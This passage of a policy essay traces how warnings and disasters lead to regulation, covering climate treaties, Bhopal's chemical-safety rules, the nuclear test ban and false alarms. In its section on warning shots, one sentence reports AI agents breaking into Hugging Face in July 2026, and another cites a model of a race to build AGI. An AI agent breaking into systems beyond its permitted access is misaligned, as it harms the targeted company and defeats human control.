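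The first warning to reach a head of government came in November 1965, when a panel of scientists sent President Lyndon Johnson *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. Its chapter on carbon dioxide, to which Keeling contributed, said that rising levels of the gas could change the climate in ways that harm people. The panel expected carbon dioxide to rise by between 14% and 30% by 2000. The actual rise was 15.5%, according to a press article in Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015). The article calls the panel's predictions remarkably prescient, although the actual rise was near the bottom of the predicted range.

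The warning would have been easy to miss because the report also dealt with sewage, soil contamination and farm waste, according to the summary in Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*. The panel proposed special taxes on polluters in general. For carbon dioxide, however, it suggested only research into ways to offset the warming, such as scattering reflective particles on the sea, and did not suggest burning less fuel.

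In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight other scientists reviewed the evidence on carbon dioxide and warming for the US National Academy of Sciences. They compared the computer models of two research groups and looked for anything the models left out that could cancel the warming, but found nothing. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C. Congress then asked for a larger study, which in 1983 recommended more research instead of restrictions on fuel.

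### The warming from each doubling

Arrhenius had noticed that each time carbon dioxide is multiplied by the same factor, temperature rises by roughly the same amount. Going from 280 to 560 ppm therefore adds about as much warming as going from 560 to 1,120, although the second step takes twice as much gas. This is because the carbon dioxide already in the air blocks the wavelengths it absorbs best, so extra gas mainly blocks those it absorbs weakly.

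If S is the warming from one doubling, C the present concentration and C₀ the concentration at the start, then:

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Before industry, the concentration was about 280 ppm. For 2026, CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, gives 427.7 ppm. The ratio is 1.53 and its base-2 logarithm is 0.61, so the air has gone through about six-tenths of a doubling. With S = 3°C:

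3 × 0.61 ≈ 1.8°C

The table shows the same calculation for older values of S and for the current range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2021 the IPCC gave 3°C as its best estimate of S.

| Estimate | S in °C | Warming at 427.7 ppm in °C |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5 to 6 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| Callendar, 1938 | about 2 | 1.2 |
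| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| IPCC likely range, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

Arrhenius's value was too high, but within a factor of about two of the modern estimate. Charney's central value is still the best estimate after more than forty years, though the range around it has narrowed.

Thermometers show a little under 1.5°C of warming, less than the formula's 1.8°C. The formula gives the warming after the oceans have fully warmed, which takes centuries. It also leaves out other greenhouse gases, which add warming, and the particles in smoke, which reduce it. These omissions partly cancel, so a close match between the formula and measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* reports such a match. Carbon dioxide rose by about 21% in the forty years after Charney's meeting and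 the Earth warmed by 0.66°C, about what one would expect if S were 2.5°C.

### Which date was the warning

The lag to the 1992 treaty is 96 years from Arrhenius, 27 from the report to Johnson and 13 from Charney.

Neither Arrhenius nor Callendar, whose paper would make the lag 54 years, warned of any harm, so both dates are too early.

There is a reasonable case for 1979, because no authoritative body had agreed on how much warming to expect before Charney's group met that year. In the early 1970s, some scientists still thought that smoke and dust might cool the Earth more than carbon dioxide warmed it. An official who read the 1965 report had seven years of good carbon dioxide measurements, but only a range of guesses about the gas's effect.

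But a warning only has to give people good reason to investigate, as Lucy Deane's report on asbestos did. By that standard, 1965 is the fairest date for the first warning about climate change. The panel described a possible harm, had measurements of its cause and addressed a government that could pay for research. One could also choose 1963, when experts from the Conservation Foundation, an American charity, met to discuss the danger. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act* (Oreskes, 2023) discusses the foundation's work.

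The treaty came about a century after the first calculation, but only about 25 years after the warning. Scientists needed some of that time to work out how serious the problem was. 1979 is the better date for when governments knew enough to restrict emissions.

### Three treaties and rising emissions

Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, led to negotiations on a treaty. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in New York in May 1992 and began signing it in Rio de Janeiro the next month. The convention aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. It asked rich countries to try to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty if they failed.

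The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It took effect only in 2005. The United States never ratified it, and it set no limits for China or India.

Under the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015 and in force from November 2016, nearly every country makes a pledge but chooses its own target. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

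A treaty is an effective control only if it reduces the harm. Fossil fuels released about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1992, and CSIRO expects them to release 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, about 70% more. At a climate sensitivity (S) of 3°C, the 1992 concentration of about 356 ppm would eventually cause 1.0°C of warming, compared with 1.8°C for today's concentration. More than two-fifths of the eventual warming from carbon dioxide therefore comes from the increase in concentration since governments agreed in 1992 to prevent it.

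Emissions might have grown even faster without the treaties, so this doesn't prove that the treaties achieved nothing. Total emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3% a year over the last decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Forty economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while still growing. Climate Action Tracker estimates that current policies would lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100 (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026). The group's 2015 forecast was about 3.6°C.

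Cheaper solar panels and wind turbines explain much of this improvement. Public subsidies helped make them cheap, though it is hard to say how much of that support governments would have given without a treaty. The lag has probably ended if its end is defined as the point when policies began to make emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, though nobody can say exactly when that happened. If it ends only when global emissions start a lasting fall, it has run for 61 years since 1965 and is still running.

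### The position in late 2026

Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first decline since the pandemic year of 2020. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Earlier declines in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009 each lasted one year, according to The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026). Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects another rebound once the oil shortage ends. Total emissions are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of fires and damage to forests.

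The United Nations estimates that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Even if every country carried out its plans, emissions would fall by at most 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026).

The United States has almost left the treaty system. It was the first industrialised country to ratify the 1992 convention, with the Senate's unanimous approval, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. A month later it gave notice that it was leaving the convention too, which no other country has done. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary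 Notification)* (2026). Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would first have to bring the country back into the convention, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

The other governments met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 but failed to agree on a main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and say that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weak funding promises. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure more to a small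 group of countries that had blocked any wording on fossil fuels.

The accounts differ on who was unreasonable, but they all describe decisions that need consensus, so a few determined governments on either side can block one. Some countries made progress outside the formal talks, where about 80 signed up to a goal of having electricity supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035.

### Why governments were slow

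Warming was hard to detect at first. At Callendar's rate of 0.003°C a year, fifty years of warming would add 0.15°C, about as much as the average temperature can change from one year to the next. The world also stopped warming between the 1940s and the 1970s, partly because smoke from industry reflected sunlight. Scientists could not say with much confidence that the harm had begun until 1995, when the IPCC concluded that the evidence pointed to a human influence on the climate. Governments had signed the convention three years earlier. Slow detection helps to explain the delay before 1992 but not the growth in emissions afterwards.

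Cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefits come later. Economists compare the two using a discount rate, which reduces the value of a future benefit for each year of waiting. At 5% a year, preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth 76 cents today. At about 1.4%, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, it is worth about $25. People who accepted the same science could therefore disagree widely about how much to spend. Politicians had another reason to wait, because most would have left office before voters noticed any benefit.

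Countries can also benefit from other countries' cuts without making their own, which economists call free riding. Imagine 100 identical countries. Each can make a cut that costs it 10 and prevents damage worth 30, spread equally across all 100. A country that acts alone pays 10 and gets back 0.3. If all of them act, each pays 10 and gets back 30, so each is better off by 20. But any single country can still save 9.7 by dropping out, whatever the others do.

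Fear of free riding affected American policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would limit rich countries' emissions without new commitments from developing ones. Developing countries replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem, an argument about fairness that would remain even if no country could free ride. The United States alone accounts for nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850, according to the Associated Press's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

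The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that free riding explains less than most people think, and that governments adopt or reject climate policies mainly because of domestic conflicts between industries that would gain and industries that would lose. Almost no country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which seems to support their view. But this is weak evidence, because each country chooses its own target and so gives up little by staying in. Free riding better explains why the treaties require so little than why some countries do more than their neighbours. Free riding does not make agreement impossible, since countries agreed much faster on a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

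Companies that stood to lose from limits on emissions also tried to cast doubt on the science. From 1989 to 2002 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal, car and other companies, argued that scientists knew too little to justify such limits. Exxon, one of its members, had employed its own climate researchers since the late 1970s.

Supran and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. They found that 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on how they were compared with actual temperatures. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the forecasts of independent scientists. The forecasts had an average skill score of 72%, where 100% is perfect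 and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000.

ExxonMobil's public advertisements put far more weight on doubt than its scientists' forecasts justified. In an earlier study, Supran and the historian Naomi Oreskes found that about 80% of the internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the climate, while about 80% of the corresponding newspaper advertisements expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew about global warming. An accurate forecast does not show that the scientists who made it were certain at the time, and some of the forecasts came from outside researchers.

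Bryant and May had hidden cases of phossy jaw, but Exxon's researchers published much of their work, and any government could find similar forecasts in the Charney report. Exxon did harm by making settled findings look unsettled to voters and politicians. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many years of delay this added, but it cannot explain much of the delay before 1988, because hardly any government was then proposing limits for companies to oppose.

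## How disasters lead to rules, and how the rules weaken

Unlike climate change, a gas leak or a bomb test alerts the public to a danger on a single day, and governments have sometimes agreed on new rules within months of such an event. But many disasters change no law, and governments have since cut back some of the rules that others prompted.

### From an accident to a rule

An accident that leads to a rule usually does so in four steps. People outside the industry see the harm, they broadly agree on a cause, somebody has a proposal ready, and a body with the power to adopt it does so. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described a similar process with three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds office. When the three meet, a "window" opens briefly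 and advocates try to get their policy adopted.

Kingdon called a disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later gave the term a stricter meaning. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm a particular place or group, or show that such harm is possible, and officials and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which will hold people's attention. Bhopal fits the definition easily, but phossy jaw and climate change do not.

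In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland says his earlier view, that disasters make the cause of a problem clearer, was incomplete at best. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had carried weapons through airport checks and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but it also passed many older proposals on aviation security, along with the Patriot Act, much of which the political right had wanted for years. These laws passed before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004.

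After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for schools. Congress passed harsher penalties and more funding for school security, both within its power. A ready proposal and a body able to adopt it seem to matter more to whether a law passes than an accurate diagnosis of the cause. DeLeo and colleagues therefore warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster.

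### What a warning shot is

A warning shot is a limited accident that makes people take a larger danger seriously. Although Bhopal was a catastrophe for the city, it was a warning shot for the United States about chemical plants at home.

Writers on AI use "warning shot" in several other senses. EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves it for a global catastrophe that makes people more careful about human extinction. *The AI Safety community* counts alarming test results and the release of a powerful product among warning shots. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, uses the literal meaning, in which a soldier fires a warning shot and nobody gets hurt, which is closer to a near miss. *Warning shots* also applies the term to events with little direct harm, such as the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

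Gwern also points out that calling an event a "warning shot" is a judgment, since someone else may see the same event as a minor bug. The definition used here is circular. If an accident counts as a warning shot only when people take it seriously, then warning shots always work. The leaks at the Bhopal plant in 1981 and 1982 could have been warning shots, but the managers did not treat them that way. Birkland's word "potential" avoids the circularity by including events that people ignored.

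### From Bhopal to the process-safety rules

The measures usually credited to Bhopal came between four months and eleven and a half years after the disaster, and most were also responses to another accident.

| Measure | Adopted | Time after the leak | Other accidents behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Chemical Process Safety | March 1985 | under 4 months | none |
| India's Environment (Protection) Act | May 1986 | 17 months | Delhi acid leak, 1985 |
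| US right-to-know law | October 1986 | 22 months | Institute leak, 1985 |
| US Clean Air Act amendments | November 1990 | 6 years | Texas plant explosion, 1989 |
| US workplace process-safety standard | February 1992 | 7 years | Texas plant explosions, 1989 and 1990 |
| US chemical-accident rule | June 1996 | 11½ years | those behind the 1990 law |

Industry acted first. According to AIChE, company leaders petitioned it immediately after the Bhopal leak to organise work on preventing catastrophic releases, and it introduced the Center for Chemical Process Safety on 23 March 1985. Union Carbide had published its investigation only three days earlier, so this work began before there was agreement on how the water got into the tank. The petition makes this the clearest link between the disaster and any later measure. But companies are free to ignore the Center's guidance.

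India's Act let the central government set pollution limits, control hazardous substances and close plants that broke the rules. Its preamble cites a 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm and does not mention Bhopal. The preamble is weak evidence about motive, because citing an international decision let Parliament legislate on matters otherwise left to the states. The Act's timing and its attention to hazardous substances suggest that Bhopal influenced it considerably. A leak of oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, from a Delhi factory in December 1985 probably did too.

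The Delhi leak also led to a new liability rule. In December 1986 India's Supreme Court held that a company running a hazardous business must pay for the harm it causes, with no exceptions. Under the older English rule, a company could escape liability by showing that a stranger had caused the accident. The new rule, known as absolute liability, would have defeated a sabotage defence like Union Carbide's, but the court never applied it to Union Carbide because the case settled.

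The American right-to-know law made companies tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they held, and made many of them publish how much they released each year. Bhopal had made the need for this obvious, since the people living next to the plant did not know what was in the tanks or what to do if it escaped. Campaigners already had models in the right-to-know laws that Philadelphia passed in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983. It became hard to argue that such accidents happened only in India after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent about 135 people to hospital in August 1985.

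Bhopal was only one of the disasters that led to the rules of the 1990s. An explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, and another at a nearby chemical plant killed 17 in July 1990. That month the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed its process-safety standard, drawing on guidance that industry bodies had written since Bhopal. The standard requires companies to analyse hazards, maintain safety equipment and review changes before making them. Such a review would have covered the decision to switch off the refrigeration at Bhopal.

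In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress told OSHA to finish this standard and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a second rule to protect people outside the plants. The Texas explosions might have led to the OSHA standard even without Bhopal, but they explain the EPA rule less well, because nearly all the people they killed were workers.

This sequence supports a finding that DeLeo and colleagues report from research on floods, that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for new policy and governments are more likely to act as experience of a problem builds up. But none of the American laws made companies give up their stocks of dangerous chemicals. Bayer, a later owner of the Institute plant, still kept methyl isocyanate there when an explosion killed two workers in 2008, and gave it up only in 2011.

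### What the victims did not get

The people of Bhopal gained much less from the disaster than people living near American plants did. The Indian government took over all the victims' claims and sued Union Carbide in New York, but the American courts sent the case to India. In 1989 the government, which had asked for about $3.3 billion, settled for $470 million without the victims' agreement.

*Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), from IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, puts the Bhopal settlement at about $568 per victim, which implies some 827,000 victims. Divided among only the more than 550,000 people the government counted as injured, the settlement comes to roughly $850 each, which is still little for anyone who could no longer work.

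No official of the American parent company ever stood trial in India. In 2010 a Bhopal court convicted seven Indian managers of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years, and they went free on bail. The Indian government later asked the Supreme Court to reopen the settlement, and the court refused in 2023. Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, says it did not take on the liability. IHRB dates the purchase to 1994, the year Union Carbide sold its Indian subsidiary.

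Chemical waste remained at the abandoned Bhopal plant for four decades. In January 2025, lorries took 337 tonnes of it to an incinerator at Pithampur, in the same state, where residents protested against its arrival. Burning it took until the middle of that year, and the soil and groundwater at Bhopal were still polluted.

IHRB thinks the rule of absolute liability has probably improved how companies behave in India, though it admits that the absence of another disaster like Bhopal does not prove this. It adds that some companies have instead responded by trying to separate themselves from businesses that might face large claims. A liability rule does little for victims if the court has no power over the company that can afford to pay.

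### From Bravo to the partial test ban

On 11 March 1954 the American government announced that some islanders and servicemen had been unexpectedly exposed to radiation and were well. Three days later the *Lucky Dragon* reached port in Japan with a sick crew, and newspapers soon reported the story. *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024) quotes a National Security Archive account that describes a panic over radioactive tuna and a change in world opinion that helped start the movement behind the test ban.

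The early steps are easy to connect to Bravo. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing, and later that month Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. By the following year more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Scientists then kept public attention on the issue by measuring strontium-90, a radioactive substance from fallout, in milk and children's teeth.

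The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, less than five years after Bravo. But the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the next month exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times Bravo's yield. The three countries signed a treaty in August 1963, nine years and five months after the accident.

The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It allowed them underground if no radioactive debris crossed a border. Its preamble lists ending radioactive contamination among its aims. This is good evidence that concern about fallout shaped the agreement, but a dispute about verification would have produced the same limits. Other countries could detect a test in the air from far away, while an underground test could look like an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The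 Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both leaders more eager to reach an agreement. The Bravo test explains why the public demanded a ban much better than it explains why the ban came in 1963.

The treaty was a compromise that still allowed underground testing, so the superpowers went on developing weapons that way. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground. France and China did not sign the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

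After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments adopted two treaties within five months, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The treaties required much less of governments than a test ban did. They could also be drafted by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which did not exist in 1954 and which both sides in the Cold War had since joined.

### How the chemical rules weakened

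The EPA's chemical-accident rule covers nearly 12,000 American sites. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that summer, which led to a stricter version of the rule on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office.

The next administration paused the main additions, and most never took effect, according to the EPA's history of the rule. That administration repealed several of them in December 2019. The Biden administration restored many on 11 March 2024. On 12 March 2025, the EPA under President Trump announced that it would reconsider them.

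EPA published its proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), on 24 February 2026. The proposal would cut back outside audits, public information, employee participation and the duty to analyse safer technology, according to Mills and Brogdon's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (2026). Existing plants would no longer have to do that analysis at all, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). That analysis is the part of the rule closest to Kletz's advice to keep less of a dangerous chemical or replace it. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

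The official justification for the change, published by the White House budget office (OMB), is that the 2024 additions partly duplicate OSHA's standard, that the change would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year, and that no specific data show that some of the requirements reduce accidents. Duplicate requirements do cost companies money, and regulators should have to show that a rule works. But plants had until May 2027 to meet the main new requirements, so nobody could have measured their effect. Most of the 2017 version never took effect either. Regulators will never be able to collect the evidence if each administration cancels the additions before plants have to comply.

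A third rule has taken even longer. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled some ten million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required response plans for the worst possible spills of oil and of other hazardous substances into water. The EPA issued its rule on the other substances only in 2024. In October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026), the agency moved the deadline for companies to file these plans from June 2027 to June 2030, forty years after Congress required them.

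The chemical-accident rule has tightened and loosened with each change of president, while its 1990s core has survived. This doesn't fit neatly with the usual explanation for such weakening, that memory fades, or with the economist Anthony Downs's 1972 argument that public alarm about a problem subsides as people realise what solving it would cost. Voters haven't turned against such rules either. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026), an article in a left-wing outlet, cites a poll in which 82% of Trump's supporters wanted stronger federal protection from toxic pollution. Public attention probably fades, which makes weakening a rule less politically risky, while companies still pay to comply every year and so have a steady reason to object.

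The Chemical Safety Board shows how a new disaster can bring that attention back. Congress created it in the 1990 amendments because existing agencies were not investigating chemical disasters well enough, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). The Board investigates why an accident happened, even if no rule covered the cause, while OSHA and the EPA mainly check whether a company broke a rule. It cannot make rules, but companies and state regulators have adopted many of its more than 1,000 recommendations. The Board called the EPA's proposal "a significant step backwards".

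President Trump has repeatedly proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board's funding, arguing that it duplicates other agencies, and Congress has refused each time. On 26 May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The Board began investigating within a day. At the time, a House committee was preparing to debate cutting the Board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. Longview's representative sat on the committee and promised to fight for the money.

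KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that the committee then approved $14 million, though the full House, the Senate and the president still had to agree. The disaster probably helped, but Congress had also protected the Board in years without a disaster.

### When a warning shot changes nothing

Some incidents do too little visible harm to attract wide attention. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it got little attention outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, damaged no equipment but caused petrol queues and led the White House to get involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes from these cases that disruption to daily life attracts more attention than technical sophistication or physical damage.

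People can draw opposite conclusions from even a frightening accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did no visible damage outside the plant, so the nuclear industry could tell Congress that its layers of safeguards had worked. Oil companies could not say the same after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because television had shown pictures of oil-soaked birds. Birkland found that the companies appeared before Congress less often after the spill, and that they spoke about oil spills in general rather than this one.

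Even enormous harm does not always lead to stronger rules. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. The origin of the virus is still unsettled, so advocates of tighter laboratory rules cannot cite an agreed cause. This explains only part of the failure, because stockpiling masks or testing sewage for viruses would help against a pandemic of any origin.

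Rivalry can also make a warning ineffective. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In a simplified example, two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would cost each of them D, whoever caused it. If the disaster happens, the winner ends up with 100 − D and the loser with −D. The winner is 100 better off than the loser whether D is 10 or 1,000, so learning that the disaster would be worse gives neither side a reason to let the other win. If each side thinks its own system is safer, the warning may even speed up the race.

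The argument assumes that one side cannot make a disaster less likely by holding back, which is too pessimistic if one side's restraint would slow the other. In the model, a severe enough warning can still work by prompting governments to impose liability or make the winner share the gains. The test ban fits the model fairly well, because it reduced fallout without stopping either superpower from competing.

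A common objection to relying on disasters is that the rules they produce guard mainly against a repeat, and there is good evidence for this. The Oil Pollution Act phased in double hulls for tankers, but these did nothing to prevent the 2010 blowout of the *Deepwater Horizon* well, which spilled more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. But rules can be broader when they respond to several different accidents. OSHA's standard covers fires and explosions as well as toxic gas, and it requires each company to look for its own hazards instead of checking for the mistake that caused the last accident.

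Some rules adopted after a disaster do not guard against another like it. The EPA's accident rule did not cover ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded in West, Texas, and the stricter version that followed did not add it.

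## Early action and false alarms

Acting on the first warning seems better than waiting for a disaster, because rules that follow a disaster come too late for the people it harmed. But how well early action works depends on how often warnings are right. A history of disasters doesn't show how often they are right, because it leaves out false alarms and dangers that people averted.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

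Suppose scientists warn of 100 hazards, of which 20 are real. Governments cannot tell which, and they act on half of each kind:

| | Government acts | Government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is real (20) | 10 averted disasters | 10 disasters |
| Danger is not real (80) | 40 false alarms | 40 forgotten warnings |

A government needs to know how often a warning is followed by a disaster. A historian can't learn this by studying only the ten disasters, because that leaves out the four out of five warnings in this example that were wrong. The historian will find an ignored warning before every disaster, and may well conclude that governments should listen to warnings.

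Averted disasters are hard to count for a different reason. If restrictions prevent a real harm, nothing happens, and people may remember the warning as a false alarm, meaning a warning that led to restrictions although the danger was absent or much smaller than feared.

### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency's two volumes have this selection problem, because nobody drew their cases at random from a list of warnings. The first volume, from 2001, covers overfishing, X-rays, asbestos and CFCs. The agency chose topics for the second, from 2013, on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health. The new cases included lead in petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and second-hand tobacco smoke.

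The 2013 volume has nine chapters on health hazards that governments missed. The editors concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, that companies had often been slow or obstructive, and that independent research had been valuable. In the first volume, the European Environment Agency found that misplaced certainty that there was no harm had delayed action in most cases. Lack of political will seemed to matter even more than lack of trusted information. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* include monitoring for long-term effects, comparing a technology with its alternatives, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern.

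The finding that the evidence was sufficient depends heavily on hindsight and the choice of cases. The findings about the causes of delay are more useful, but they lack a comparison with false alarms. Companies also deny dangers that do not exist, so officials can learn very little from a denial about whether a danger is real.

### The search for false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works.

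They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later science had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. They judged that four cases met both conditions.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, list every case with its classification. Counting the entries confirms both figures:

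| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists still undecided | 32 | mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | autism and the MMR vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States began requiring a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not appear to operate in people.

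Food irradiation kills bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. The World Health Organization found the method safe in 1981.

The other two cases involved natural diseases. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop, but the blight did far less damage than it had the year before.

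In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 influenza, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The syndrome affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

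One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The committee never properly discussed this, and some members privately thought distribution would take too long. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong. That is fair given the evidence officials had in March, but a stockpile would have let them wait for more evidence.

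Hansen and colleagues' study shows that critics of regulation had chosen most of their examples badly. It does not support their stronger conclusion that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Four of the 88 accusations held up, but that does not measure the share of precautions that were unnecessary. Estimating that share would require listing all precautionary measures, including those nobody complained about, and checking a random sample.

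If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Some may never be settled, because banning a product prevents people from gathering the experience that would show it to be safe. The definition of a false alarm also excludes cases where the risk was real but small and the rules were excessive, which may be the most common kind of overreaction.

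In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the researchers called uncertain risks real without evidence of harm. In some cases, he writes, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The list gives this criticism some support, because it classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk when American regulators generally recognise the flavouring as safe. But it also classes the risk from mad cow disease as undecided, although more than 170 people in Britain have died of the human form, so not all the mistakes favour precaution.

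### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs were popular in fridges and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that the same stability let them drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

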